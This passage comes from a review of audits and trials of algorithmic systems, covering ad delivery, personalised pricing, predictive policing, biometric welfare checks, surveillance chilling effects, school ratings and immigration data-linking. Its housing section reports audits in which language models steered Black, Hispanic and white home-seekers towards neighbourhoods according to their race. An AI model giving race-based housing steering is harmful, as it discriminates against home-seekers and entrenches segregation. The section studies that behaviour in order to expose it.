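With the VRS on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, the system narrowed the gap partly by showing the advertisement less to both of the groups compared. When the researchers declared the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the uncorrected result. They ran this test with only one product, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary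 extension is weaker than the system the settlement required.

The loss of reach was avoidable. Imana and colleagues split the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In nearly all of the 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in each group than a single campaign with the VRS. Most advertisers do not know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them using its estimates of race. Separate budgets for each race might also fall under HUD's August 2026 objection to treatment by race.

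### Different prices for different customers

Companies can also use personal data to estimate how much a customer is willing to pay and set the price accordingly, a practice called personalised or surveillance pricing. Critics fear that protected groups will pay more. Defenders reply that it could work like a progressive tax, with richer customers paying more. To find out who is right, an audit has to test whether prices differ, whether personal data causes the difference, and which groups pay more.

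Three US groups, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, tested the grocery app Instacart in September 2025. Volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) analyses 193 of the 437 submissions and excludes the rest as incomplete or wrong. Instacart showed 74% of the items at more than one price. For those items, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13% and reached 23%. At one Seattle supermarket the same basket cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93.

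Differences in the prices paid by age, race, gender and income were small and not statistically meaningful. The same was true of past use of Instacart, which the researchers recorded for only some of the stores. This fits Instacart's reply, quoted in Briefly's *Study shows that Instacart was charging different amounts for the same items*, that the price tests were random and used no personal demographic data. But 193 volunteers across five stores are too few to rule out a small racial gap. Groundwork Collaborative also points out that Instacart's pricing software can use age, household income and past purchases, though the experiment showed no sign that it did.

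The report estimates that the price differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year, or about 7% of what Instacart says a US household of four spends on groceries. That would be the difference between always seeing the highest prices and always seeing the lowest. If the app picks prices at random for each order, most of the gains and losses would cancel out over a year. Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

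Price gaps were much larger for taxi rides. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. They compared fares on 30 routes in 17 states, generally within six minutes of each other, and also ran 12 tests in person, according to a letter from Consumer Reports (2026) to the US consumer regulator. The Miami Herald's *Uber, Lyft accused of charging different fees for the same rides* reports that all 30 routes had at least two clusters of prices and that fares on the same route differed by as much as 163%. The median gap was around 50%.

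Uber and Lyft both deny that they base prices on who the rider is. Uber says its prices update in real time, and Lyft says that even two minutes can make a big difference. According to WSOC-TV, Lyft also argues that dozens of volunteers checking one route may have looked like a surge in demand and pushed up the price. CBS News found similar price differences when eight people opened the apps at the same time with their phones side by side, which weakens the timing explanation but doesn't address Lyft's argument about demand.

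A difference in fares does not by itself show that personal data caused it. To test that, researchers would have to request the same ride from two accounts that differ only in their history, many times and in random order. After the investigation, US lawmakers wrote to Uber and Lyft, still asking whether they used personal data to set individual fares, according to New India Abroad's *Jayapal questions Uber, Lyft over AI-based fares*. Maryland and Connecticut have restricted surveillance pricing.

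### Language models as housing advisers

People looking for a home can now ask a language model where to live and use the property site Zillow inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. This creates a risk of steering, which means guiding home-seekers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race or another protected trait. An audit by Liu and others found that GPT-4 steered Black and white users towards areas where their own group was the majority.

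Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, extended this test to seven models in New York, Houston, Chicago and Los Angeles. They work with the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination. They told each model that it was an estate agent advising a Black, Hispanic or white buyer, or a buyer of unstated race, and asked for five zip codes (US postcode areas). One prompt gave only the buyer's race. A second added preferences, such as good schools and a quiet area, and a third also asked the model to infer the buyer's priorities. Repeating each combination 20 times produced 20,160 data points.

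The researchers checked whether each model recommended a zip code more often when more residents belonged to the buyer's own group. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The highest correlation was 0.90, for Mistral Large advising Black buyers in Los Angeles. The table below counts the statistically significant correlations. Each cell covers up to 21 tests, from seven models and three groups of buyers.

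| City | Race only | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 towards own group | 5 towards, 2 away | 3 towards, 1 away |
| Houston | 2 towards, 1 away | 4 towards, 5 away | 3 towards, 3 away |
| Chicago | 4 towards | 4 towards, 1 away | 4 towards |
| Los Angeles | 7 towards | 4 towards | 6 towards |
| All four | 17 towards, 1 away | 17 towards, 8 away | 16 towards, 4 away |

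About four of the 84 tests in each column would be significant by chance, so chance doesn't explain all of the significant results. But most tests found no significant pattern. Samad and colleagues stress that adding preferences often increased the number of models that steered. In the totals, the increase came entirely from recommendations away from the buyer's own group. The prompts with preferences also had four times as many replies, which makes weaker correlations easier to detect.

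Another weakness of the counts is that each correlation covers only one group of buyers. A model that recommended the same mostly white areas to everyone would appear to steer white buyers towards their own group and Black buyers away from theirs. This may explain some of the results from Houston, where the models often recommended mostly white areas to Black and Hispanic buyers after inferring their priorities.

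A direct comparison in Chicago gives clearer evidence because the requests differed only in the buyer's race. When the buyers were families who wanted good schools, parks and safety, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black buyers to mostly Black areas on the South Side, many of which had low incomes and high unemployment. They directed white and Hispanic buyers, and buyers of unstated race, mainly to better-off areas on the North Side. This would count as steering in a paired test of an estate agent.

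Newer models have replaced all seven, and a September 2026 test of newer ones found almost no unequal treatment. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the requests of 150 invented renters in New York, each with a list of 120 real listings. Lo varied only cues to the renter's identity, such as the name or a statement that the renter had a housing voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 found no significant difference. The exception favoured renters who mentioned a voucher, for whom Claude's choices were $27.60 a month closer to the cheapest suitable rents. A further 105 comparisons, of the recommended neighbourhoods, also found no significant difference.

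The models gave everyone rather poor advice. For 39% of their recommendations, the list contained another flat that was cheaper, closer to work and no smaller. The better flat typically cost $900 a month less.

The improvement in Lo's test could come from the newer models or from an easier task, so it does not show that newer models have stopped steering. The models in Lo's test chose from a list that gave each flat's rent, size and commute, while those in the four-city audit had to name areas from memory, which leaves more room for associations between race and place. Neither study tested the same models on both tasks or compared them with human estate agents given the same requests.

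Both studies used invented home-seekers, so nobody moved house because of the advice. Real users saw Facebook's housing advertisements, but Ali and colleagues counted views and clicks and did not track where anyone moved. A paired audit can isolate the system's part in unequal treatment. To estimate the effect on residential segregation, researchers would also need to know how many people rely on the system, how often they follow its advice, and where they would have moved without it.

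## Randomised trials with police, welfare claimants and home-seekers

A randomised trial can supply this missing comparison by assigning people, places or days at random to either a system or an alternative. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference.

### Patrol maps drawn by software and by analysts

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested the forecasting formula behind PredPol. Each day the software and a human crime analyst separately marked twenty squares, about 150 metres wide, as likely sites of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. When they had spare time on duty, they went to the marked squares and dealt with what they saw there. The trial produced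 510 usable days of data.

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues reported that crime fell by 7.4% at the average patrol time on days with the software's map. On days with the analysts' map, it fell by about half as much, and that fall was not statistically significant. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the software's map prevented more crime than the analysts'.

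In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared the arrests made on the same days. The table totals their counts across the three divisions, using their adjustment for unequal numbers of days in North Hollywood.

| | Analysts' map | Software's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
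| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests inside the marked squares | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| White | 11.8% | 9.8% |

The racial shares of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the marked squares. The result for whole divisions is precise but is weak evidence about the software, because 94% of the arrests on its days took place outside the squares it had marked. The result inside the squares is more relevant but much less precise: the Black share of arrests was 7 percentage points higher on the software's days, and a rough calculation from these counts gives a margin of error from 2 points lower to 17 points higher. The trial therefore found no evidence that the software added racial bias to arrests, but it was too small to rule out a moderate amount.

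Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled on days when the software chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the software's squares also contained about twice as many recorded crimes. Arrests per crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and did not change significantly in the other two. This suggests that officers were no more inclined to make arrests in the software's squares, though residents still saw about twice as many.

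Arrests also make up only 1.6% of the roughly 1.5 million contacts the Los Angeles police have with the public each year. The software could therefore have changed whom officers stopped and searched without changing whom they arrested, though the researchers think this unlikely.

The trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, because Mohler and colleagues thought it would be neither practical nor ethical to use areas with no policing as the comparison. If the analysts were already sending too many officers to Black neighbourhoods and the software did the same, the trial would have found no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased under both maps.

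The trial also could not detect a long-run feedback loop like the one in the urn model. The software updated its forecasts every morning using the past year's crime reports, which came from both the software's days and the analysts' days. If patrols on the software's days had distorted those reports, the analysts would have used the same distorted reports, and comparing the two sets of days would not have revealed the problem. The trial lasted no more than 239 days in any division. Its forecasts relied on crimes that victims usually report, so a runaway loop was less likely than it would be with drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be justified if a police force feeds arrests, discretionary offences or personal information into such a system.

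Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had a financial interest in the result as co-founders and directors of PredPol. Randomisation limits how far such an interest can affect the data, but it does not prevent bias in the choice of outcomes or the wording of conclusions. Independent trials could settle the matter, but there are few. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, cites a 2024 review of place-based prediction that screened 161 studies and found six that met its strictest standard. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime.

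### The same kind of map with different policing

In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) tested extra police patrols in Pittsburgh. They split each of the city's six police zones in half and randomly chose which half got the extra patrols first. The halves then alternated weekly for a year. At any time officers had 36 hot spots to visit, covering 0.5% of the city. Half were chronic hot spots, chosen by counting the past year's serious violent crimes. The other half were temporary, chosen because a neural network trained on crime reports and emergency calls predicted a flare-up there.

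Hot spots in the patrolled halves received about 13 patrols a week, compared with 2 in the other halves, where officers did not know the predictions. The hot spots in the patrolled halves had 24 fewer serious violent crimes over the year, a drop of 25.3%, and 25 fewer non-white victims, a drop of 39.7%. The researchers found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring blocks. Only foot patrols had a significant effect.

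The police recorded four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. With so few, the patrols cannot have added a large racial gap in arrests. However, the police department's own analysts counted the arrests, and the researchers report no figures for stops or searches. They also stress that the result depends on the department's instructions, which told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement.

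The temporary hot spots also spread the patrols more widely, covering 9.0% of the city over the year, compared with 1.8% for the chronic ones. A forecast that changes every week may therefore place less of the burden on the same few streets. But the trial can't separate the value of the forecast from that of the extra patrols, because the other hot spots received hardly any.

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared crime forecasts with ordinary crime maps. Three districts sent officers on overtime to blocks that a statistical model rated as likely to have a property crime within a month. Three matched districts sent them to places with recent clusters of such crimes. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (RAND, 2014) found no significant difference in crime between the two groups. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.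 The police also cut the hours they spent on the trial by more than 60% between its start and end.

The Shreveport trial shows more about what officers do with a forecast. In two of the districts, they stopped people who were breaking local ordinances or seemed suspicious, asked them about recent burglaries, and searched those with serious records or outstanding warrants. In the third, they concentrated on truancy and drugs. Property crime in the first two districts fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months, but the reduction did not last, and RAND could not determine the cause. RAND's summary gives no results by race, although officers have far more discretion when stopping people for minor offences than when responding to a reported burglary.

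Shreveport also shows how the way people use a forecast can create a feedback loop. After some months, the police added the locations of recent arrests and street interviews to the maps at officers' request. The places where officers had stopped people then helped guide later patrols. One command tried to avoid returning to places it had just patrolled, which would have weakened the loop.

### Identity checks for food rations in India

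India's public distribution system sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. Some dealers keep part of a family's ration, or record a sale that never took place and sell the grain elsewhere. The state of Jharkhand tried to stop this by requiring customers to pass a biometric check, usually of a fingerprint, linked to their number in Aadhaar, the national identity system. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the change with a randomised trial and a comparison over time. In the trial, 87 of 132 sub-districts introduced the checks early, and the rest followed in May 2017.

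Researchers measure this kind of fraud as leakage, the gap between the grain the government sends to dealers and the grain households receive. In early 2017, before the checks reached the comparison areas, leakage there was about 20%. The randomised part of the study found that the checks did not reduce leakage and made collecting rations more costly for customers. In the 2020 version of their paper, the researchers estimated that households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost 10% of their benefits.

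The checks failed to reduce fraud because they targeted fake ration cards, which were at most 3% of the total. A fingerprint reader can confirm a customer's identity, but it can't detect whether the dealer has given her 20 kilograms of rice or 15. The rule applied to everyone, but it affected disadvantaged groups most, because households without a linked card tended to be poorer, less educated and from lower castes.

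In July 2017 the state began using the sales records from the new machines to decide how much grain to send each dealer. According to the records, the average dealer in the early areas had by then built up about a month's supply of unsold grain. The state deducted this stock from the next deliveries, but many dealers no longer had it. In the first month, 1.6 million more people in the early areas got no rations. Leakage fell over the following months, but of every 100 kilograms that the state held back, households lost about 49 and dealers about 51. After complaints from both, the state suspended the policy within four months.

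Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell but that the reforms did serious harm, with 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries losing access at some point. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object that this makes the fall in corruption sound like a result of the randomised trial. The estimated fall comes from comparing the months before and after July 2017, when both groups of sub-districts changed policy together. They also argue that the state mostly recovered grain that dealers had taken earlier, without reducing corruption in a lasting way, and they call the identity checks "pain without gain".

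Their first objection is correct, and it means the two findings are not equally well supported. The evidence that identity checks alone harmed some eligible people without reducing fraud is experimental, and stronger than the evidence that linking sales records to deliveries reduced fraud. That reduction also largely faded within three months. Muralidharan and colleagues think the same link could have worked without harming households if the state had ignored old stocks and started from zero. They extrapolate this from differences between the two groups of areas, which had built up different amounts of unsold grain.

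### Reminders of surveillance

The ration trial tested a system that people could not avoid using. A chilling effect is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign some people to live in a country without surveillance. Instead, they remind a random half of their participants that someone may be watching, then measure what participants say or how willing they are to say it.

*Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016), an early and much-cited study, showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes in Iraq and asked how willing they were to comment. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, participants who supported or tolerated surveillance became less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them, and more willing when they thought most agreed. This suggests that monitoring may especially silence minority opinions.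 But 255 people is a small sample for a result that depends on the combination of a reminder of surveillance, a person's attitude to it and the perceived majority opinion.

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) studied 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the state has repeatedly monitored internet traffic and punished critics. One group read that the government might have access to their online activity, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a third read neither message. The surveillance reminder reduced answers to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know better which answers are risky.

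The promise of encryption had no detectable effect, perhaps because people did not believe it. The 3.3-point figure measures only the added effect of a reminder. Everyone in the study already lived under state surveillance, and those who feared it most may not have answered an online survey, so the total effect of surveillance could be much larger. But in daily life people rarely read a warning just before giving an opinion, so a single reminder may have less effect outside the survey.

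*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far on everyday internet use in a democracy. The researchers contacted 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users up to 19 times over six weeks. Each time, they randomly assigned whether a person was exposed to an account of how companies or governments collect people's data. After such an account, participants felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details online than they themselves did at other times.

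People who had seen more of these accounts in total were not reliably less comfortable than people who had seen fewer. The effect may wear off quickly, or the result may reflect the design, because separate random draws give most people similar totals and leave little difference to measure. The study measured self-reported comfort but not what people searched for or posted, so it can't show how much lawful behaviour they gave up.

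Other experiments have had mixed results. Festic and colleagues list one by Stubenvoll and Binder, who taught 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection in different ways and found no significant effect on their behaviour. In another, by Strycharz and Segijn, the effect of advertisers' tracking varied with the method of collecting data and was more common in the United States than in the Netherlands. These experiments do not exactly repeat Stoycheff's test, so they do not refute it, but they are evidence against a general rule that any reminder of surveillance silences people. The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that a picture of watching eyes makes people more generous. Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments on this in 2017 and found no overall effect.

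### School information and the choice of a home

Housing trials test whether better data can help people move to places they would otherwise have overlooked. In the United States, low-income families can receive a housing voucher that pays part of their rent and can in principle be used in many neighbourhoods. For *Housing Search Frictions* (2020), the economists Peter Bergman, Eric Chan and Adam Kapor worked with a national website that lists rentals for these families. They randomly added local school ratings to listings and tracked which homes families looked at and where they moved.

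Families who saw the ratings tended to choose areas with better-performing schools. The researchers used the searches and moves to estimate what families had believed about schools before seeing the ratings. Families had underestimated the schools in a given kind of neighbourhood, which had led them to areas with weaker and more segregated schools. An analyst who ignored this mistake would have concluded that families valued school quality, relative to a short commute, only half as much as they did. The defenders' argument about better records also applies to these renters, who had been judging schools by a rough impression of the area.

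The effect of school ratings depends on who sees them. These families had little money and knew little about schools farther away, so a rating could widen their search. If every home-seeker sees the same rating, richer families can outbid them for homes near the best schools. This may have happened when school ratings spread across the United States. A trial on one website can't detect such competition because it includes too few families to change local rents.

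What the rating measures also matters. A school's average test score depends heavily on its pupils' family backgrounds. A growth score, which measures how much pupils improve from one year to the next, is less closely tied to income and race. Suppose 80% of pupils pass a maths test at a school in a rich suburb and 55% at one in a mixed town, but pupils in the town improve faster. Average scores would steer parents to the suburb, while growth scores would steer them to the town.

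The education researchers David Houston and Jeffrey Henig tested this in a survey experiment, *The Effects of Student Growth Data on School District Choice* (2021). They asked a national sample of Americans to imagine moving to a new metropolitan area with children and to choose one of its largest school districts. On average, people who saw growth data chose districts that were less white and less affluent. In a later experiment, *The "Good" Schools* (2023), they asked parents to choose between schools within one district. Seeing growth scores clearly led parents to make less segregated choices only when they did not also see average scores. This limits the finding's practical value, because states that publish growth scores usually publish averages too.

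Participants in these two experiments stated their choices without having to pay rent, commute or enrol a child, so their choices may differ from real moves. Bergman and colleagues observed real moves, but only by families with vouchers, who also need a landlord willing to accept the vouchers.

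## Natural experiments with linked, published and withheld data

Researchers use natural experiments to study effects that a trial with voucher families can't show, such as what happens when everyone looking for a home sees the same school ratings. In these experiments, a government or company changes a data system for its own reasons, and the change reaches some places before others.

Suppose a programme starts in county A in 2010 and in county B in 2013. Between 2009 and 2011, the share of households on food stamps falls from 21% to 17% in A and from 20% to 18% in B. The two-point fall in B estimates what would have happened in A without the programme, so the programme's estimated effect is the other two points of A's four-point fall. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. With hundreds of counties and many start dates, a single local event is unlikely to explain the result.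 The estimate is still wrong if food stamp use was already changing at different rates in A and B, or if people in B changed their behaviour before the official start.

### Published school ratings

GreatSchools, a US non-profit, rates public schools from 1 to 10, and property websites such as Zillow show the ratings next to homes for sale. Until 2017 the ratings depended almost entirely on pupils' test results. They are aggregate scores for schools, and nobody used them to watch or score a family, but they can be used to test another of the critics' claims, that publishing centralised data helps richer people sort themselves into better areas.

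Hasan and Kumar (2018), in *Digitization and Divergence*, used the school-ratings site's expansion from 4,643 zip codes in five states in 2006 to about 20,500 across the country in 2012. They compared zip codes two standard deviations apart in school performance, roughly the gap between one that outperforms 84% of the others and one that outperforms 16%. House prices in such zip codes diverged by a further $2,249 after one year of ratings and $8,996 after four. However, the first-year figure in the paper's results section is $3,513, and at that rate the four-year figure would be about $14,000.

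The peer-reviewed version of 2024, *Who Captures the Value from Organizational Ratings?*, measures school performance by test scores from before the ratings went online. It estimates:

log(price) = β₁A + β₂(S × A) + zip-code effect + county-and-year effect + error

A is 0 until the ratings go online and 1 from the following year. S is the zip code's average earlier test score, in standard deviations from the mean. The zip-code effect removes lasting differences between places, and the county-and-year effect removes anything that moved a whole county's prices in a given year. β₂ measures how much more closely prices follow school scores once the ratings are online.

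The estimate of β₂ was 0.052, so prices in a zip code with schools one standard deviation above average rose by 5.3% relative to a zip code with average schools. The researchers put this rise at $3,812, on top of an existing gap of $70,608, but they seem to have applied the percentage to the gap instead of the price. For the average home in their sample, worth $226,162, a rise of 5.3% is about $12,000. The percentage is therefore more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

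The mix of residents also changed. Relative to an average zip code, one with schools a standard deviation better gained 54 households with incomes above $100,000, on a previous difference of 633. It also gained 71 white and 14 Asian residents and lost 52 Hispanic residents, while the number of Black residents did not change significantly. These shifts are small compared with the average zip code's roughly 9,900 white and 2,900 Hispanic residents. The population figures begin in 2010, so they can't be used to measure what changed in the states that had ratings earlier.

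The timing of the ratings looks fairly unbiased. GreatSchools usually published a whole state's ratings at once, after processing its files, rather than choosing zip codes by school quality. The study found no link between the publication date and a zip code's earlier prices, incomes or racial composition.

But publishing by state also leaves few separate dates to compare, and more than half of the states were added in 2012. The years studied include the housing crash of 2008 and the recovery. If homes near high-scoring schools recovered faster everywhere, the estimated effect of the ratings would include part of that difference, because the county-and-year effect does not remove growing differences within a county. Prices near better and worse schools did move in parallel before the ratings appeared, which supports the study. In the 2018 version, homes in zip codes with above-median schools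 were 38% more expensive than the rest a year before the ratings and 63% more expensive three years after. The estimated effect of the ratings accounts for only a small part of that increase.

GreatSchools rejects the charge that it contributes to segregation. Its chief executive, Jon Deane, said that "information drives equity" and that low-income parents deserve to know how their schools are doing (Barnum and LaMarr LeMee 2019, *GreatSchools Ratings Are Skewed*). He also pointed to the voucher trial, where poorer families used the ratings to reach better schools (Samuels 2019, *Are GreatSchools Ratings Making Segregation Worse?*). Kumar said in the same article that publishing school information is good and that the sorting was an unintended consequence. The findings of the trial and the rollout study are compatible, because the trial left out the richer families who compete for the same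 homes.

In 2017 GreatSchools began to count pupils' progress and gaps between groups of pupils. The rollout study ends in 2015, so it does not cover the present ratings. The change had a limited effect at first. Barnum and LaMarr LeMee found that, of 88 schools around Denver with mostly low-income Black and Hispanic pupils, 25 scored above average on progress but only one did overall. Sun Journal's *GreatSchools says it is working to improve its ratings* reports that a 2022 study by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers, working with GreatSchools, found that progress ratings were not highly correlated with race and predicted school quality much better than test scores did.

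### Fingerprints linked to immigration records

Secure Communities is a clearer case of linkage, because it joined personal records that the government already held. When US police book someone into a jail, they take fingerprints and send them to the FBI for a criminal records check. Under Secure Communities, the FBI automatically passed the prints to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with its database of travellers, visa applicants and people with immigration violations. If there was a match and grounds for deportation, ICE could ask the jail to hold the person for up to 48 hours so that ICE could take them into custody. Before this, officers had to interview prisoners about their immigration status, and they covered fewer than 15% of local jails.

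ICE connected the first counties in October 2008 and the last in January 2013. Counties could refuse to hold people but could not keep their fingerprints from the immigration authorities. About 454,000 people were deported through the programme by 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impact of Immigration Enforcement on Labor Markets* (2026). Some 21% of them had no criminal conviction, and 19% had been convicted of a violent crime. The government suspended the programme in 2014 and revived it in 2017.

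Alsan and Yang (2018), in *Fear and the Safety Net*, asked whether it also affected people whom nobody could deport. They studied households headed by US citizens who had not finished high school, and compared Hispanic with white households:

effect = (change for Hispanic − change for white households) in connected counties − (the same difference) in counties not yet connected

This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone in a county, such as a factory closing. After a county joined the programme, the share of Hispanic households on food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points, from about 21%. The share receiving Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 1.6 points, a drop of 30%. Black households, which had little reason to fear the programme, showed no such fall.

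Alsan and Yang attribute the effect to citizens' fear of exposing relatives or friends. States ask food stamp applicants for the names, citizenship status and Social Security numbers of everyone in the household, and check immigrants' status through SAVE, a federal database. Almost all states promise not to pass the information to ICE, so people seem to have avoided the benefits office because of a link between two other agencies. Differences between places support the explanation. The effect was larger where more households included non-citizens, and smaller where more of the Hispanic residents were Puerto Rican or Cuban and faced little risk of deportation. It almost vanished in "sanctuary" cities, which did not enforce all of ICE's requests. People who had claimed before also stopped, so not knowing about the benefits can't be the whole reason.

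The figures come from surveys, and frightened people might hide their benefits from an interviewer. Alsan and Yang checked this in four states that publish food stamp records by race, and found the gap between records and survey answers did not change. *State sanctuary policies and the immigration enforcement activities across US counties* offers less support for their finding on sanctuary cities. It covers statewide policies and found no statistically significant link between them and food stamp or Medicaid use, although only 12 states had such a policy and the estimates were in the expected direction.

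The start dates are a bigger problem. States signed agreements with ICE an average of 15.5 months before all their counties had joined. In *Reconsideration of Secure Communities rollout reveals preemptive local-federal cooperation in immigration enforcement*, Vargas Nunez, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that enforcement began to rise at the signing. The chance that ICE asked a county to hold at least one person in a given month rose by 6.2 percentage points, and the chance of at least one deportation by 2.4 points. Enforcement also rose around the counties' official start dates, but it was already rising before then, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of joining.

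This weakens every study that uses the official dates. Comparing Hispanic with white households does not solve the problem, because extra enforcement fell almost entirely on Hispanic people. If fear also began at the signing, Alsan and Yang counted some frightened households in their "before" period and probably underestimated the effect. But they saw no change in benefit use before the official dates, and they found that ICE's requests rose by 15% in the months just after those dates, with no earlier trend. One study measures the number of requests and the other whether a county had any, which may explain part of the disagreement.

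Transfers to ICE and deportations rose clearly after the signing only in counties that already had an agreement allowing local officers to do immigration work. Some of the extra enforcement therefore came from officers who already cooperated, not from the automatic link.

### Crime and jobs after the link

Miles and Cox (2014), in *Does Immigration Enforcement Reduce Crime?*, found that Secure Communities had no observable effect on the overall crime rate, although the government had promised it would reduce crime. *Estimating the Effects of Immigration Enforcement on Local Policing and Crime* examined critics' fear that police would arrest people just to have their immigration status checked, and found no clear change in arrest patterns in the largest cities.

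Police statistics miss crimes that victims do not report. In *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024) avoided this problem by using a national survey that asks people about crimes against them and whether they told the police. Before the programme, Hispanic victims reported 33% of crimes. After a county joined, that rate fell by 9 percentage points. The share of Hispanic people who were victims in a given month rose from 0.9% to about 1.05%, which the researchers estimate as 1.3 million additional crimes over two years. They found no overall change for other groups. The number of reported crimes stayed the same because more crimes took place but victims reported a smaller share of them.

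Gonçalves and colleagues argue that criminals took advantage of victims reporting fewer crimes. The programme also made Hispanic workers poorer, which could have led some of them into crime, but that should have raised the Hispanic share of arrests, which fell in records from 75 cities. The 2024 draft estimated that a 10% drop in reporting raises crime by about 5%, while *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), a later version, estimates 7.9%. These studies also rely on the official dates, so the objection about early enforcement applies to them. Even if that objection is right, a researcher who looked only at the police's own database would have wrongly concluded that nothing had happened.

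Supporters also hoped that US-born workers would gain jobs. East, Hines and colleagues (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Immigration Enforcement*, found that employment fell among immigrants who were probably undocumented, partly because some who stayed in the country worked less. Employment and hourly wages also fell for US-born people. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only US-born people who gained jobs in this study were less educated workers in the very lowest-paid occupations. Another study it summarises found that the home care workforce shrank by 7.5% and that US-born workers did not fill the gap. Detention, deportation and fear caused these effects, and a government could cause them without a fingerprint database, but the link made it possible to check everyone who was arrested.

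### Searches after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, which revealed that the agency collected internet users' data on a large scale. Because the disclosures made existing surveillance public, researchers can use them to test for a chilling effect in what people actually read and search for, rather than in survey answers. The design is weaker than a staggered rollout because everyone heard the news at about the same time. Without unaffected places to use as a comparison, researchers have to compare sensitive topics with others.

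In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the disclosures, depending on the analysis, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

With only 48 articles, one news event can move the total. Fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 both drew readers to subjects related to terrorism shortly before the disclosures, and that interest would have faded even without them. Penney's comparison articles do not remove this problem, because the two events would have affected those articles less. The sudden drop is better evidence than the long decline, because many other things could have reduced interest in terrorism over the following year.

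Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker made a wider comparison in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, using 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the US government, or to embarrass the user in front of friends. After the disclosures, searches for terms rated as likely to cause trouble with the government fell by a few per cent compared with the rest. A later version covers 41 countries and finds that health searches also fell, which is a clearer loss to users than reading less about topics such as car bombs.

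A single news event is less likely to explain this result, because the ratings came from people outside the research team and many terms served as the comparison. But Google publishes only an index of relative popularity, which does not show how many people stopped searching or whether they moved to another search engine. Both studies found effects in the same direction as the Swiss and Kazakh experiments. They support the claim that news of surveillance reduces some lawful reading and searching, at least for a while, but they do not support a precise estimate of the reduction.

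### Surveillance and repression in China

Most people in the United States who changed what they searched for had little reason to expect an arrest, but in China the police can act on what they learn about political opponents. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) argues that a dictatorship that can't tell its opponents from its supporters has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by paying for public services. Once digital surveillance reveals who the opponents are, the dictatorship can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

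Xu tested this with the spread of digital surveillance systems across Chinese counties, again comparing counties before and after they got a system with counties at other stages of the rollout. After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The finding fits the theory and is one of the few estimates that connect a surveillance system to arrests. But Chinese authorities did not roll out the systems in random order. If they started where they expected unrest, arrests might have risen there anyway. Parallel trends before the rollout make this less likely, but they can't rule out that officials knew of unrest still to come.

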